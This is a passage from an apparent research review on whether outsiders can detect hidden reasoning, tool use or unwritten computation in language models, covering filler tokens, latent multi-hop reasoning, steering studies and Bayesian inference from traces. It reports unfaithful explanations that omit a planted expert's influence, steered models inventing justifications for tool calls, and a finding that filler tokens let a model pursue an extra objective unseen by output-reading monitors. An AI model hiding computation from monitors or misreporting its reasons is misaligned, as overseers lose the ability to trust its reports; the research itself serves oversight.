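|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.37 | +1.87 | +1.77 | +1.41 |
| Single-step sums | +1.17 | +0.39 | +0.14 | +0.58 |
| Factual lookup | +1.90 | +0.13 | +0.57 | +0.27 |
| StrategyQA | +2.57 | +0.72 | +2.17 | +0.29 |

Both adjusted GSM8K scores were above zero, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.32 to 2.45 for Thinking and 0.75 to 2.16 for Instruct. On a second system with different hardware and lower numerical precision, the scores were +1.80 and +1.45.

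The unadjusted score fails on the control tasks. Thinking scored higher on factual lookup than Instruct did on GSM8K, and five of the eight control scores across both systems were significantly above zero. After the adjustment, only Instruct's score on single-step sums was significantly above zero (+0.58, p = 0.046), and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a score that doesn't differ significantly from zero may still not be zero. For Instruct, even the gap between GSM8K and single-step sums could be chance, since a rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a p-value of about 0.07. Thinking's gap is much too large to be chance. But comparing scores between tasks is questionable, because the researchers calculated the z-scores separately for each task. Small differences between prompts on easy sums could therefore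 end up on the same scale as large differences on GSM8K.

StrategyQA gave weaker results. Instruct's adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero on both systems, while Thinking's depended almost entirely on entropy slope. The researchers attribute this to the yes-or-no format, in which a guess is right half the time, so the features that depend on accuracy can't vary much.

Accuracy on GSM8K was also surprisingly low, at 40% for both models with the step-by-step prompt. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured about 90% for an earlier Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. The gap may be because the software often failed to extract correct answers from the replies. If so, the errors would also affect paraphrase consistency and the two features based on accuracy.

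### Length as a confound

The length adjustment can remove a real sign of reasoning along with the effect of length. Suppose answers of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens have mean entropies of 1, 2 and 3. A line based on the logarithm of length predicts all three values perfectly, so every residual is 0 and the feature adds nothing to the score. That is the right result if entropy rose only because the answers were longer. But if reasoning made the answers longer and thereby raised their entropy, the numbers would be the same, and the adjustment would erase the effect the researchers wanted to detect.

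The second possibility is realistic. According to *LSPO* (2025), the length of a reasoning model's response indicates how difficult the problem is for the model and helps predict whether the answer is right. Singh and colleagues recognise that their adjustment can't separate the two cases and that they would need to change the length directly. For example, they could pad the direct answers with irrelevant text, although experiments with filler tokens suggest that even meaningless text can let some models do extra computation.

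The lengths also hardly overlap. On StrategyQA, nearly all the direct answers had 5 or 6 tokens, while about 95% of the neutral answers had more than 100, so adjusting for length is nearly the same as adjusting for the prompt itself. As a check, the researchers divided the GSM8K questions into three groups by the length of the step-by-step answer. The score was positive in all three groups for both models, and significant in five of the six cases. But within each group they were still comparing very short direct answers with much longer ones.

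The adjusted scores may also partly reflect noise in the short answers. Entropy slope contributed most to Thinking's score on GSM8K, but its average z-scores were almost equal for the three kinds of answer (−0.03 for direct, −0.06 for step-by-step and +0.10 for neutral). Even so, neutral answers were on average 1.22 units closer to step-by-step answers than to direct ones on this feature.

This could happen in two ways. The neutral and step-by-step slopes may rise and fall together from question to question, which would be a real resemblance. Or the direct slopes may just vary more, as expected when a line is fitted to six tokens instead of several hundred. For example, if half the direct answers had a slope of −2, the other half had +2, and all the other answers had 0, the average slopes would be equal, but this feature alone would give a score of +2.

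The researchers could test this by comparing each neutral answer with the direct and step-by-step answers to a different question. If the score stayed just as high, it would not depend on any resemblance between answers to the same question.

### Rewording the question and adding a barking dog

Of the three features an outsider can measure, paraphrase consistency contributed most to the GSM8K scores. The idea behind a paraphrase test is that a model relying on familiar wording should be more likely to change its answer when the wording changes than a model that works through the quantities.

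The test in this study was coarse. Instruct wrote two rewordings of each question, but the two were identical for 138 of the 200 questions across the four tasks, so those questions effectively had only one. For eight of the fifty GSM8K problems, the rewordings gave the model the same text again, which guaranteed a consistent answer. Leaving out those eight raised the scores by at most 0.13. Some rewordings also solved part of the problem. In one problem, the writer had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the reworded version referred to "the remaining 3".

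Anyone repeating the test should use several rewordings and read them before running it. Even then, a stable answer doesn't show that the model reasoned, because an answer from memory or a calculator would also stay the same.

For the distraction test, the researchers began every question with "The neighbor's dog barked seven times that afternoon." On the main system, the neutral answers did not align significantly with the step-by-step ones in sensitivity to distraction for either model. This fits Akimitsu's finding that an irrelevant passage hurt reasoning and non-reasoning models about equally.

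Misleading text might work better than irrelevant text. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), a model in thinking mode wrote much longer responses when the added information was misleading than when it was helpful or irrelevant. An observer could add a misleading hint and check whether the first-token delay or hidden token count rises, even if the answer stays the same. The observer would need to test many questions, because the difference in that study was an average.

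An outsider could probably calculate something close to the full score. When Singh and colleagues removed both entropy features, the score fell but remained significant on GSM8K for both models and both systems. The remaining features were the three available to outsiders and intervention sensitivity, which had little influence. On the main system, intervention sensitivity was undefined in 59% of cases and differed from zero in only 70 of 1,200, with 33 positive and 37 negative.

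### Visible steps in a test for hidden reasoning

The neutral answers were long, and anyone could read them. Their median length on StrategyQA was 254 tokens for Instruct and 1,012 for Thinking. Lei and colleagues found that long answers to mathematics problems nearly always contain reasoning, though long answers in general don't have to.

Lei and colleagues gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions with thinking switched off, or at its minimum for Gemini-3-Flash. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the text before each final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or a comparison. Its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on a sample of 600 outputs. Visible steps appeared in 5.2% of the yes-or-no answers, 45.6% of the multiple-choice answers and 99.7% of the answers to open-ended questions, which came from GSM8K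 and a harder mathematics set, MATH.

The neutral answers that Singh and colleagues collected on GSM8K therefore almost certainly showed their steps, and reading them would have been a simpler way to find out. Instruct's neutral answers were apparently direct even though they showed steps, and they still scored +1.41. For Thinking, the researchers had closed the reasoning block, which removed the text that a commercial service would hide.

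The positive scores are good evidence that both models' neutral answers resembled their step-by-step answers, subject to the doubts about length and noise, but they provide almost no evidence about hidden reasoning. Singh and colleagues define "hidden CoT" as this resemblance and state that the score doesn't prove an unseen trace exists, but the name could easily mislead readers.

Intervention sensitivity uses the model's internal activity, but it is unavailable for a bare answer because the researchers could calculate it only for replies with at least three written steps. Using internal activity also introduces confounds. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that simple classifiers of internal activity detected the format of the task rather than the mode of reasoning.

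A better test for hidden reasoning would compare the unknown short answers with two sets of short answers from one model, one with hidden reasoning on and one with it off. The two sets would look the same to the user, so most of the evidence would have to come from delay, token counts and accuracy rather than from the text.

### Accuracy on answers without visible steps

Singh and colleagues left accuracy out of their score, but when a reply shows no steps, accuracy can be strong evidence of how the model reached its answer. Lei and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they answer without steps. The table compares Qwen3-32B with thinking off but still able to write steps in its answer, and the same model under a strict instruction to give only the final answer.

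| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, strict instruction | Strict replies containing only an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 89.4% | 89.7% | 100% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 71.3% | 72.1% | 100% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 82.7% | 80.6% | 99.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 69.1% | 57.8% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K (open-ended) | 93.4% | 44.4% | 93.2% |
| MATH (open-ended) | 72.3% | 66.1% | 26.8% |

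On the yes-or-no questions, a correct answer is no evidence of reasoning, because the model did just as well without steps. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 93.4% with steps to 44.4% without them. If hidden steps help as much as visible ones, a correct bare answer is about 2.1 times as probable with hidden reasoning as without it. Ten correct bare answers in a row would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.1¹⁰, or roughly 1,700, if the model's successes are independent and it hasn't memorised the problems. This would be evidence against direct answering, but it wouldn't show which method the model used, because a calculator or several discarded drafts could also raise accuracy.

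*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning affected accuracy mainly on problems the model could partly solve, and had little effect on the easiest and hardest ones. Reference questions should therefore be ones that the model sometimes gets right.

The questions used for comparison should also have the same format as the question under investigation, because format can affect whether a model writes out steps. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes-or-no and open-ended questions, and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model replied with just an answer, and no steps, to 10.5% of the multiple-choice questions, 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions and none of the open-ended versions.

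Direct reference runs can be hard to obtain, even with a strict instruction to give only the answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B wrote out steps every time anyway and got 90% of the problems right. Someone who saw only the instruction and the accuracy would greatly overestimate how well the model answers directly. GPT-5.4 gave only an answer every time, and its accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points. Such a large drop suggests that it wasn't replacing the missing steps with hidden reasoning.

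Lei and colleagues also tried starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box for the model to complete. Four models' average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%, but some replies still contained reasoning. In one, the model wrote the calculation 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160 inside the box. In another, the model was asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress. It answered yes, compared their sizes and then corrected its answer to no.

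The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash out of this test because they couldn't confirm that the models' interfaces let a user start the reply in this way. An outsider who wants a direct reference run from such a model has to rely on its settings and the prompt's wording, and should check that the hidden token count is zero.

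## Computation that leaves no written steps

A hidden token count of zero, if accurate, means the model wrote no hidden text before its answer. The model may still have worked through several steps, because a forward pass runs through dozens of layers and each layer can use what the earlier ones produced. These steps don't appear in any trace an outsider can observe. Researchers study them by examining the internals of open models, or infer them from which problems models solve without writing anything first.

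### Steps inside a single pass

A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant", so it must already represent the noun to choose the right article reliably. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on simple tasks of this kind, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

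Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, followed longer chains inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks gives a few equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The working is

2 × 51 = 102; 102 − 21 = 81; 3 × 81 = 243; 243 − 79 = 164

DeepSeek V3 answered 31% of these problems correctly with no written steps. To find out how, the researchers used the logit lens, which shows what token the model would produce if it skipped all the layers after a given one. At the position where the answer begins, the starting values showed up in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, so the model was doing the calculation roughly in order within one pass.

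The number of layers limits how long a chain of unwritten steps can be. Writing a step down gets around this limit because the model reads the written number back in at the first layer when it generates the next token. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each value showed up inside the model just before the position where it was written.

### Dots between the question and the answer

Extra tokens can help a model even when they contain no information. Researchers call these filler tokens, and examples include a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The model processes each dot through all its layers, where it can use the question and the earlier dots, and it can then use the results from every dot to produce the answer. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel. It does not allow a longer chain of sequential steps, because the dots are the same whatever the model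 has computed, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

With dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The logit lens showed the same intermediate values in the same order of layers as before, but now spread across the dots. Filler before the question didn't help. This ability seems fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it.

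In another task, the models had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The gains from filler were smaller, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. In one example, the model failed without filler but gave the correct sum, 112, with it, and the researchers could read 77, 35 and 112 from its internal states during the filler. When the model got a sum wrong, its internal states usually still contained the two facts but not the sum.

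To test whether the answer depended on these internal states, Brauer and colleagues replaced the states at the dots with those from a similar set of equations that had a different middle value. The text stayed the same, but the answer changed in 34.7% of cases. In 6.4% it became the other problem's answer, and most of the remaining changes were errors.

An outsider would find it very hard to detect this kind of computation. If a harness adds dots to the prompt, the model processes them almost as fast as any other prompt text, and they don't add to the hidden token count. The answer would still be direct by the definition used here. Detection is much easier for someone with access to the model's internal states. The researchers recovered between 82% and 94% of the intermediate values, depending on the task and model, using a method that needed no labelled examples.

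### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

In a July 2026 study, Baherwani and colleagues tested how common the effect is among thirteen frontier models. They used three tasks with 1,000 problems each: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating a nested expression with five to seven operations, and counting the variables that a short piece of code assigns. In the main comparison, the prompt included ten solved examples, and the model had to answer immediately.

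The seventeen kinds of filler included counting, prime numbers, animal names and the word "pause" repeated. Each sequence was the same for every question, so it contained no clue to the answer. On multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on the baseline prompt, which had no filler, and 80.7% with "pause" repeated after the question. Moving the same words before the question cut the score to 73.4%, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. Removing a hint about filler from the instructions made no difference.

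The researchers report gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table covers only counting from 1 to 100, which they tried on every model. It leaves out variable counting because most of the models already did almost perfectly on it.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with counting | Multiplication, no filler | Change with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
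| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
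| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |

The 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably mostly an artefact. For most models, the researchers prevented written reasoning by starting the reply with "Answer:", but the APIs of the three models marked with an asterisk don't allow this. These models sometimes reasoned in writing, particularly on harder problems, and the researchers discarded those replies. When Opus 4.6 had to write the counting sequence itself, about 90% of its replies contained reasoning, so the few that remained came from easier problems. For comparison, Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on arithmetic when the researchers discarded replies with written reasoning, but 57% to 58% when they prevented such reasoning.

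Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The paper describes its margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but their size matches a single standard error, which is about half as wide. For a model with accuracy near 50%, a change of three or four points is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The best filler depended on the model, the task and the prompt. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, although random tokens helped only with arithmetic. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds that hurt most without solved examples helped most when the prompt included five or ten. Animal names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. The 90.6% baseline was measured on the researchers' own server, but the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems through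 a commercial gateway, so measured unaided accuracy depends partly on who runs the model.

A gain from filler also doesn't prove that the model used the filler to work on the question. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler from drawing on anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. That gain must have another cause, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention. The transplanted dots are better evidence of work on a particular question, but they come from other models and tasks.

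Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler can help a model meet an extra objective without leaving any sign for a monitor that reads only the model's output.

### Two-hop questions and longer chains

Besides arithmetic, unwritten work can include answering two-hop questions, in which a model needs one fact to look up another. For example, to give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, a model has to find Chandigarh and then its last letter, h.

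A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often read "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" can answer correctly without knowing the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

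Researchers can also rule out this shortcut with invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned separately in training, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. These models are old, but the result shows that some two-hop answers do involve two steps.

Brauer and colleagues found that, with no written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 answered 61% of questions like the one about Haryana correctly and Kimi K2 answered 69%. With dots, they scored 70% and 75%. Brauer and colleagues also cite an experiment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly without filler and 34% with 300 counting tokens. When models fail, they often have the facts they need. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model often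 retrieves the middle fact correctly but doesn't use it in its later layers, much as DeepSeek V3 retrieved two numbers but failed to add them.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a chain of unwritten steps can get. Each puzzle describes a network in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. Given the point at the end of one branch, the model must name the first point on that branch. It can do better than guessing only by tracing the connections along the branch, and longer branches make the puzzle harder.

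With its reasoning effort set to "none" and a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 did detectably better than chance on seven-step puzzles. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve puzzles with up to five steps, and the best then did detectably better than chance on eight-step puzzles in testing. A model only had to beat chance for at least one number of branches, so seven steps is an estimate of the most GPT-5.4 can do, not of what it does reliably. Models trained to write the steps out solved puzzles with twenty steps.

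The ceiling may come from training more than from the models' design. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models learned to do at least fifteen steps without writing them down by starting with easy puzzles. Other tasks also need fewer consecutive steps than they seem to. The expression ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2 has four operations, but a model can do the addition and the remainder at the same time, which leaves three consecutive steps.

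Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead in their written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tests how well upcoming tokens can be predicted from a model's internal state. The top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two positions, though predictions worked further ahead on tasks with a regular pattern.

An observer who receives a correct answer with no written steps has to consider how much that model can compute without writing them. If GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without reasoning, a calculator or hidden reasoning can make a correct product at most 1 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.02, times as likely. For GLM-4.7, which scored 31.5%, the ratio could be as high as 3.2. A short answer doesn't show that the computation behind it was simple, and models differ too much in this ability to judge one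 by another's limits.

### Replacing the reasoning with another question's

Conversely, a model might write steps and not use them. Sullivan and Koller (2026) had a particular reason to check this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, because they study reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. That reward doesn't require the reasoning text to stay readable, or even to affect the answer.

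Their swap test keeps the question but replaces the model's reasoning with text it wrote for a different question. They then measure how much less probable the original answer becomes:

effect = P(answer | question, own reasoning) − P(answer | question, swapped reasoning)

If the answer has a probability of 0.95 after the model's own reasoning and 0.10 after the swapped text, the effect is 0.85. The researchers sorted the reasoning texts for 128 GSM8K questions into ten groups by length and tested each question with five texts from its own group. Matching lengths matters because a longer text could give the model more room to compute, as filler does. If the text served only as filler, the effect should be close to zero. For a row of dots, it would be exactly zero because every question has the same dots.

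The average effect was positive for every model the researchers tested, but they tested only small models: versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B that they had trained on GSM8K. The average effect ranged from 0.92 in one version of Qwen to 0.05 in one version of Gemma, whose reasoning evidently had little influence on its answers.

A positive result shows that the content of the reasoning affects the answer. The Hidden CoT Detection Score can't show this because it only measures resemblance. But a positive result doesn't show that the model needed the steps. If the swapped text ends with a total of 82 sausages, the model may answer 82 even if it could have solved the original problem unaided. The model's own text usually states the result before the final answer, so the model could copy the number from there, however it first arrived at it.

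Sullivan and Koller partly dealt with this in a second test, which cut off each reasoning text at different points. The original answer generally became more probable as the model received more of the text, so the models usually hadn't settled on an answer at the start, again except for some versions of Gemma. Larger models might depend less on their steps for problems this easy, since Qwen3-32B solved nearly half of GSM8K when told to give only the answer. Outsiders can't run either test on a commercial model with hidden reasoning, because both require seeing and changing the reasoning text.

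### A tool call decided before the deliberation

A model may decide whether to call a tool before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the models wrote their first reasoning token. Using questions from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, they trained a simple classifier to predict from these states whether the model would call a tool.

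The classifier's score is how often it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its early predictions matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

Only some of the prompts offered a suitable tool, so the classifier may have detected that difference rather than anything like a choice. The researchers therefore also changed the internal states, adding or subtracting a multiple of the average difference between states that preceded a tool call and states that didn't. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A change of similar size based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

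In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not play music, and declined. When its internal state was pushed towards a tool call, it wrote that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models acted as judges and compared the normal and altered replies. In 58 When2Call cases, the push made Qwen3-4B call a tool and the judges agreed on a description. They found invented facts, settings or user intentions in 53 of those cases.

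This doesn't prove that deliberation usually has no effect on the outcome. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model while it read the prompt and throughout its reasoning, so their results don't show how much effect the state before the first token would have had alone. In up to a fifth of the normal runs, the prediction changed along the way, possibly because of the reasoning. Both models are also small.

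But in the altered runs the researchers knew what had caused the tool call, and the written reason was different. Claude's account of carrying the one in 36 + 59 was also wrong, but it came after the answer, when a reader might expect a reconstruction. In the altered runs, the false reason came before the tool call and led smoothly to it. Written steps that come before an answer or a tool call and seem to justify it therefore don't show that they produced it, even when they are convincing.

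## Why the same trace can come from different processes

A model can write a sensible reason for a tool call that had another cause, and a row of dots can accompany real calculation. Both cases illustrate a general argument about inferring a process from its results. Applied to a language model's answers, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The observer has only the trace.
2. Two different processes can produce the same distribution of traces.
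3. So the trace alone can't show which process ran.

Two processes that can both produce a given trace may produce it at very different rates. Suppose a model gets 4,738,291 × 6,152,847 right once in 1,000 attempts without help and nearly always with a calculator. A correct answer then favours the calculator by almost 1,000 to 1. For 8 × 6, the model writes 48 every time, with or without a calculator, so the answer is no evidence of which process produced it.

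The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument fails only if a premise is false. Cognitive scientists and philosophers were already debating similar premises in the 1970s.

### Two theories of a tilted letter

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. (Richardson and colleagues call this standard "hard equivalence" and use "strong" for a looser one.) Comparing answers can test only for weak equivalence, but whether a tool ran is a question about the procedure.

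Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour is often not enough to decide between rival theories of the process that produced it. Psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores images in a picture-like form or as abstract statements (propositions). Anderson pointed out that neither theory predicts any behaviour without specifying what the mind does with the stored material. A theorist can therefore make both theories predict the same behaviour by proposing different operations for each.

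His proof requires a one-to-one translation, f, from the states of the picture system to those of the propositional system. If the picture system changes its state by an operation T, the propositional system can imitate it by translating its own state x into a picture, applying T and translating the result back:

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

Anderson described an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind might hold a grid of filled and empty squares, turn it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. In a propositional theory, the mind might hold a list of lines, lengths and angles, and change the number for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. Both theories predict the same answers, with longer response times for letters further from upright.

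Translating back and forth takes time, so the match in timing depends on Anderson's assumption that the imitating system could run fast enough to keep pace. He thought this reasonable because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out. People who study language models, however, sometimes know enough about the hardware to rule out long hidden reasoning before a fast reply.

Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem didn't support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He listed five fallacies, including the idea that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This objection matters for tool use because a direct answer has no state that corresponds to a calculator's reply. The two processes may still produce the same traces, but Anderson's proof doesn't guarantee it.

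Anderson still thought behavioural data were useful. Many theories make different predictions, and a result that refutes one theory also refutes every theory equivalent to it. Similarly, a wrong product rules out every process in which the model gives a working calculator the right numbers and copies its result. Anderson also suggested choosing between theories by simplicity, efficiency and, if it ever became available, decisive evidence from the brain.

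*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports can't help anyone choose between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to kinds of brain state. Similarly, an observer can't estimate the number of hidden tokens from a language model's delay without knowing the model's speed.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in 1981. Suppose a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. Only finitely many conversations of that length are possible, so imagine that programmers have stored every one in which the machine's replies make sense. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line.

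*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by Block, describes a machine that would respond sensibly to whatever a judge typed, just by looking up replies. Block argues that two systems can be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour although only one is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whichever paper is right about intelligence, look-up and reasoning could produce the same replies, so an observer may be unable to tell from the replies which process produced them.

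Pure look-up cannot handle open conversation, because no computer could store a reply to every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences of just 100 tokens. But a service can easily store replies to its thousand most common questions.

Some critics think language models approximate Block's machine by relying on shallow word statistics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence from inside the models makes this view increasingly hard to defend. They discuss grokking, in which a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts solving new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same point, as expected if a general method has replaced many memorised cases. Models also repeat some training text word for word, so Beckmann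 and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task.

### An expert who is always wrong

A recent version of the argument concerns how models explain their answers. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The model explained its answer in a separate turn.

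Adding a sentence with an expert's opinion to the questions raised the rate of choosing the option the expert favored by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. But the models' explanations mentioned the expert in only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases, respectively.

Two accounts fit these results. A model may have made up its explanation from the question and the chosen option, without using the expert's opinion again, or the opinion may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh concludes that behavioural evidence can't distinguish between them. The experiment did show what changed the answers, because it compared each question with and without the sentence stating the opinion, but not what happened while the model wrote its explanation.

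### Odds and the best possible guess

Between traces that show nothing and traces that settle the matter are many that favour one process to some degree. Bayes' rule measures how far they should change an observer's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one process divided by the probability of the other, before the observer sees the trace. A 30% probability of tool use, for example, means odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is the trace's probability under one process divided by its probability under the other.

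Eftekharizadeh's figures show that a model's mention of an expert can be a misleading cue to whether it followed the expert's opinion. Qwen3-1.7B's explanations left out the expert in 98.16% of cases where the model had followed the opinion and 98.88% of cases where it had resisted. The ratio is 0.99, so leaving the expert out is almost no evidence that the model ignored the expert. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.12% of cases where it had followed the opinion and 16.70% where it had resisted, so a mention was more than five times as likely when it had resisted. If the two cases were equally common, someone who took a mention as an admission of influence would usually be wrong.

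Observers often have several cues, which they can't always combine by multiplying. Suppose the prior probability of tool use is 30%, one cue is four times as likely with a tool as without, and another is three times as likely. If the cues are independent within each process, the odds are

(3 ÷ 7) × 4 × 3 = 36 ÷ 7

which is a probability of 36 ÷ 43, or 84%.

Now suppose the first cue is that the reply took more than ten seconds to begin, and the second is that it took more than ten seconds to finish. Any reply with the first cue must also have the second, so the second adds nothing, and the odds are

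(3 ÷ 7) × 4 = 12 ÷ 7

or a probability of 63%. An observer who multiplied both ratios would have counted one delay twice.

Cues often overlap, since 2,000 hidden tokens can lengthen the delay, increase the hidden token count and raise the bill. The relevant ratio for a second cue is therefore the one among runs that already show the first. If that ratio were 1.5, the probability would be 72%. Observers can measure this ratio only from reference runs in which they recorded both cues.

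To judge a whole method, an observer can ask how often the best possible guess would be right. If two processes, P and Q, are equally likely beforehand,

best accuracy = (1 + TV) ÷ 2

TV = ½ × Σ |P(trace) − Q(trace)|

TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how different the two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible trace. The best strategy is always to choose the process that produces the observed trace more often. If TV is 0, the distributions are identical, and this strategy is no better than tossing a coin. If TV is 1, the processes never produce the same trace, and the strategy is always right.

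An invented example with three ranges of delay shows how this works:

| First-token delay | Direct answers | Tool-assisted answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 2 to 10 seconds | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Over 10 seconds | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

The differences add up to 100 points, so TV is 0.5 and the best possible accuracy from these three delay ranges on a single run is 75%. The observer reaches it by guessing "direct" for delays under two seconds and "tool" for longer ones.

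Repeating the run helps if the service uses the same process each time. Over ten independent runs, an observer who guesses "direct" when at least six replies begin within two seconds will be right about 96% of the time. If both processes produced traces with the same probabilities (a total variation distance, or TV, of 0), even a million runs would leave the accuracy at 50%.

The formula also depends on equal priors. If only 30% of answers use a tool, someone who always guesses "no tool" is right 70% of the time without looking at any trace. The best use of the delays in the table raises this to 78.5%.

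Some real processes may be hard to separate by their results. In multi-agent debate, models challenge one another's answers over several rounds. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that, with the same amount of computation, debate doesn't reliably outperform a majority vote among independent attempts by one model. An observer who knew only the accuracy and the amount of computation would often struggle to tell these two forms of iterative reconstruction apart.

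### Better traces and controlled changes

The observer has only the trace, but can often choose what it includes. Two processes may produce the same text after different delays. In the example above, recording the delay as well would raise the best possible accuracy from 50% to 75%. An extra measurement can never lower the best possible accuracy, because the observer can ignore it.

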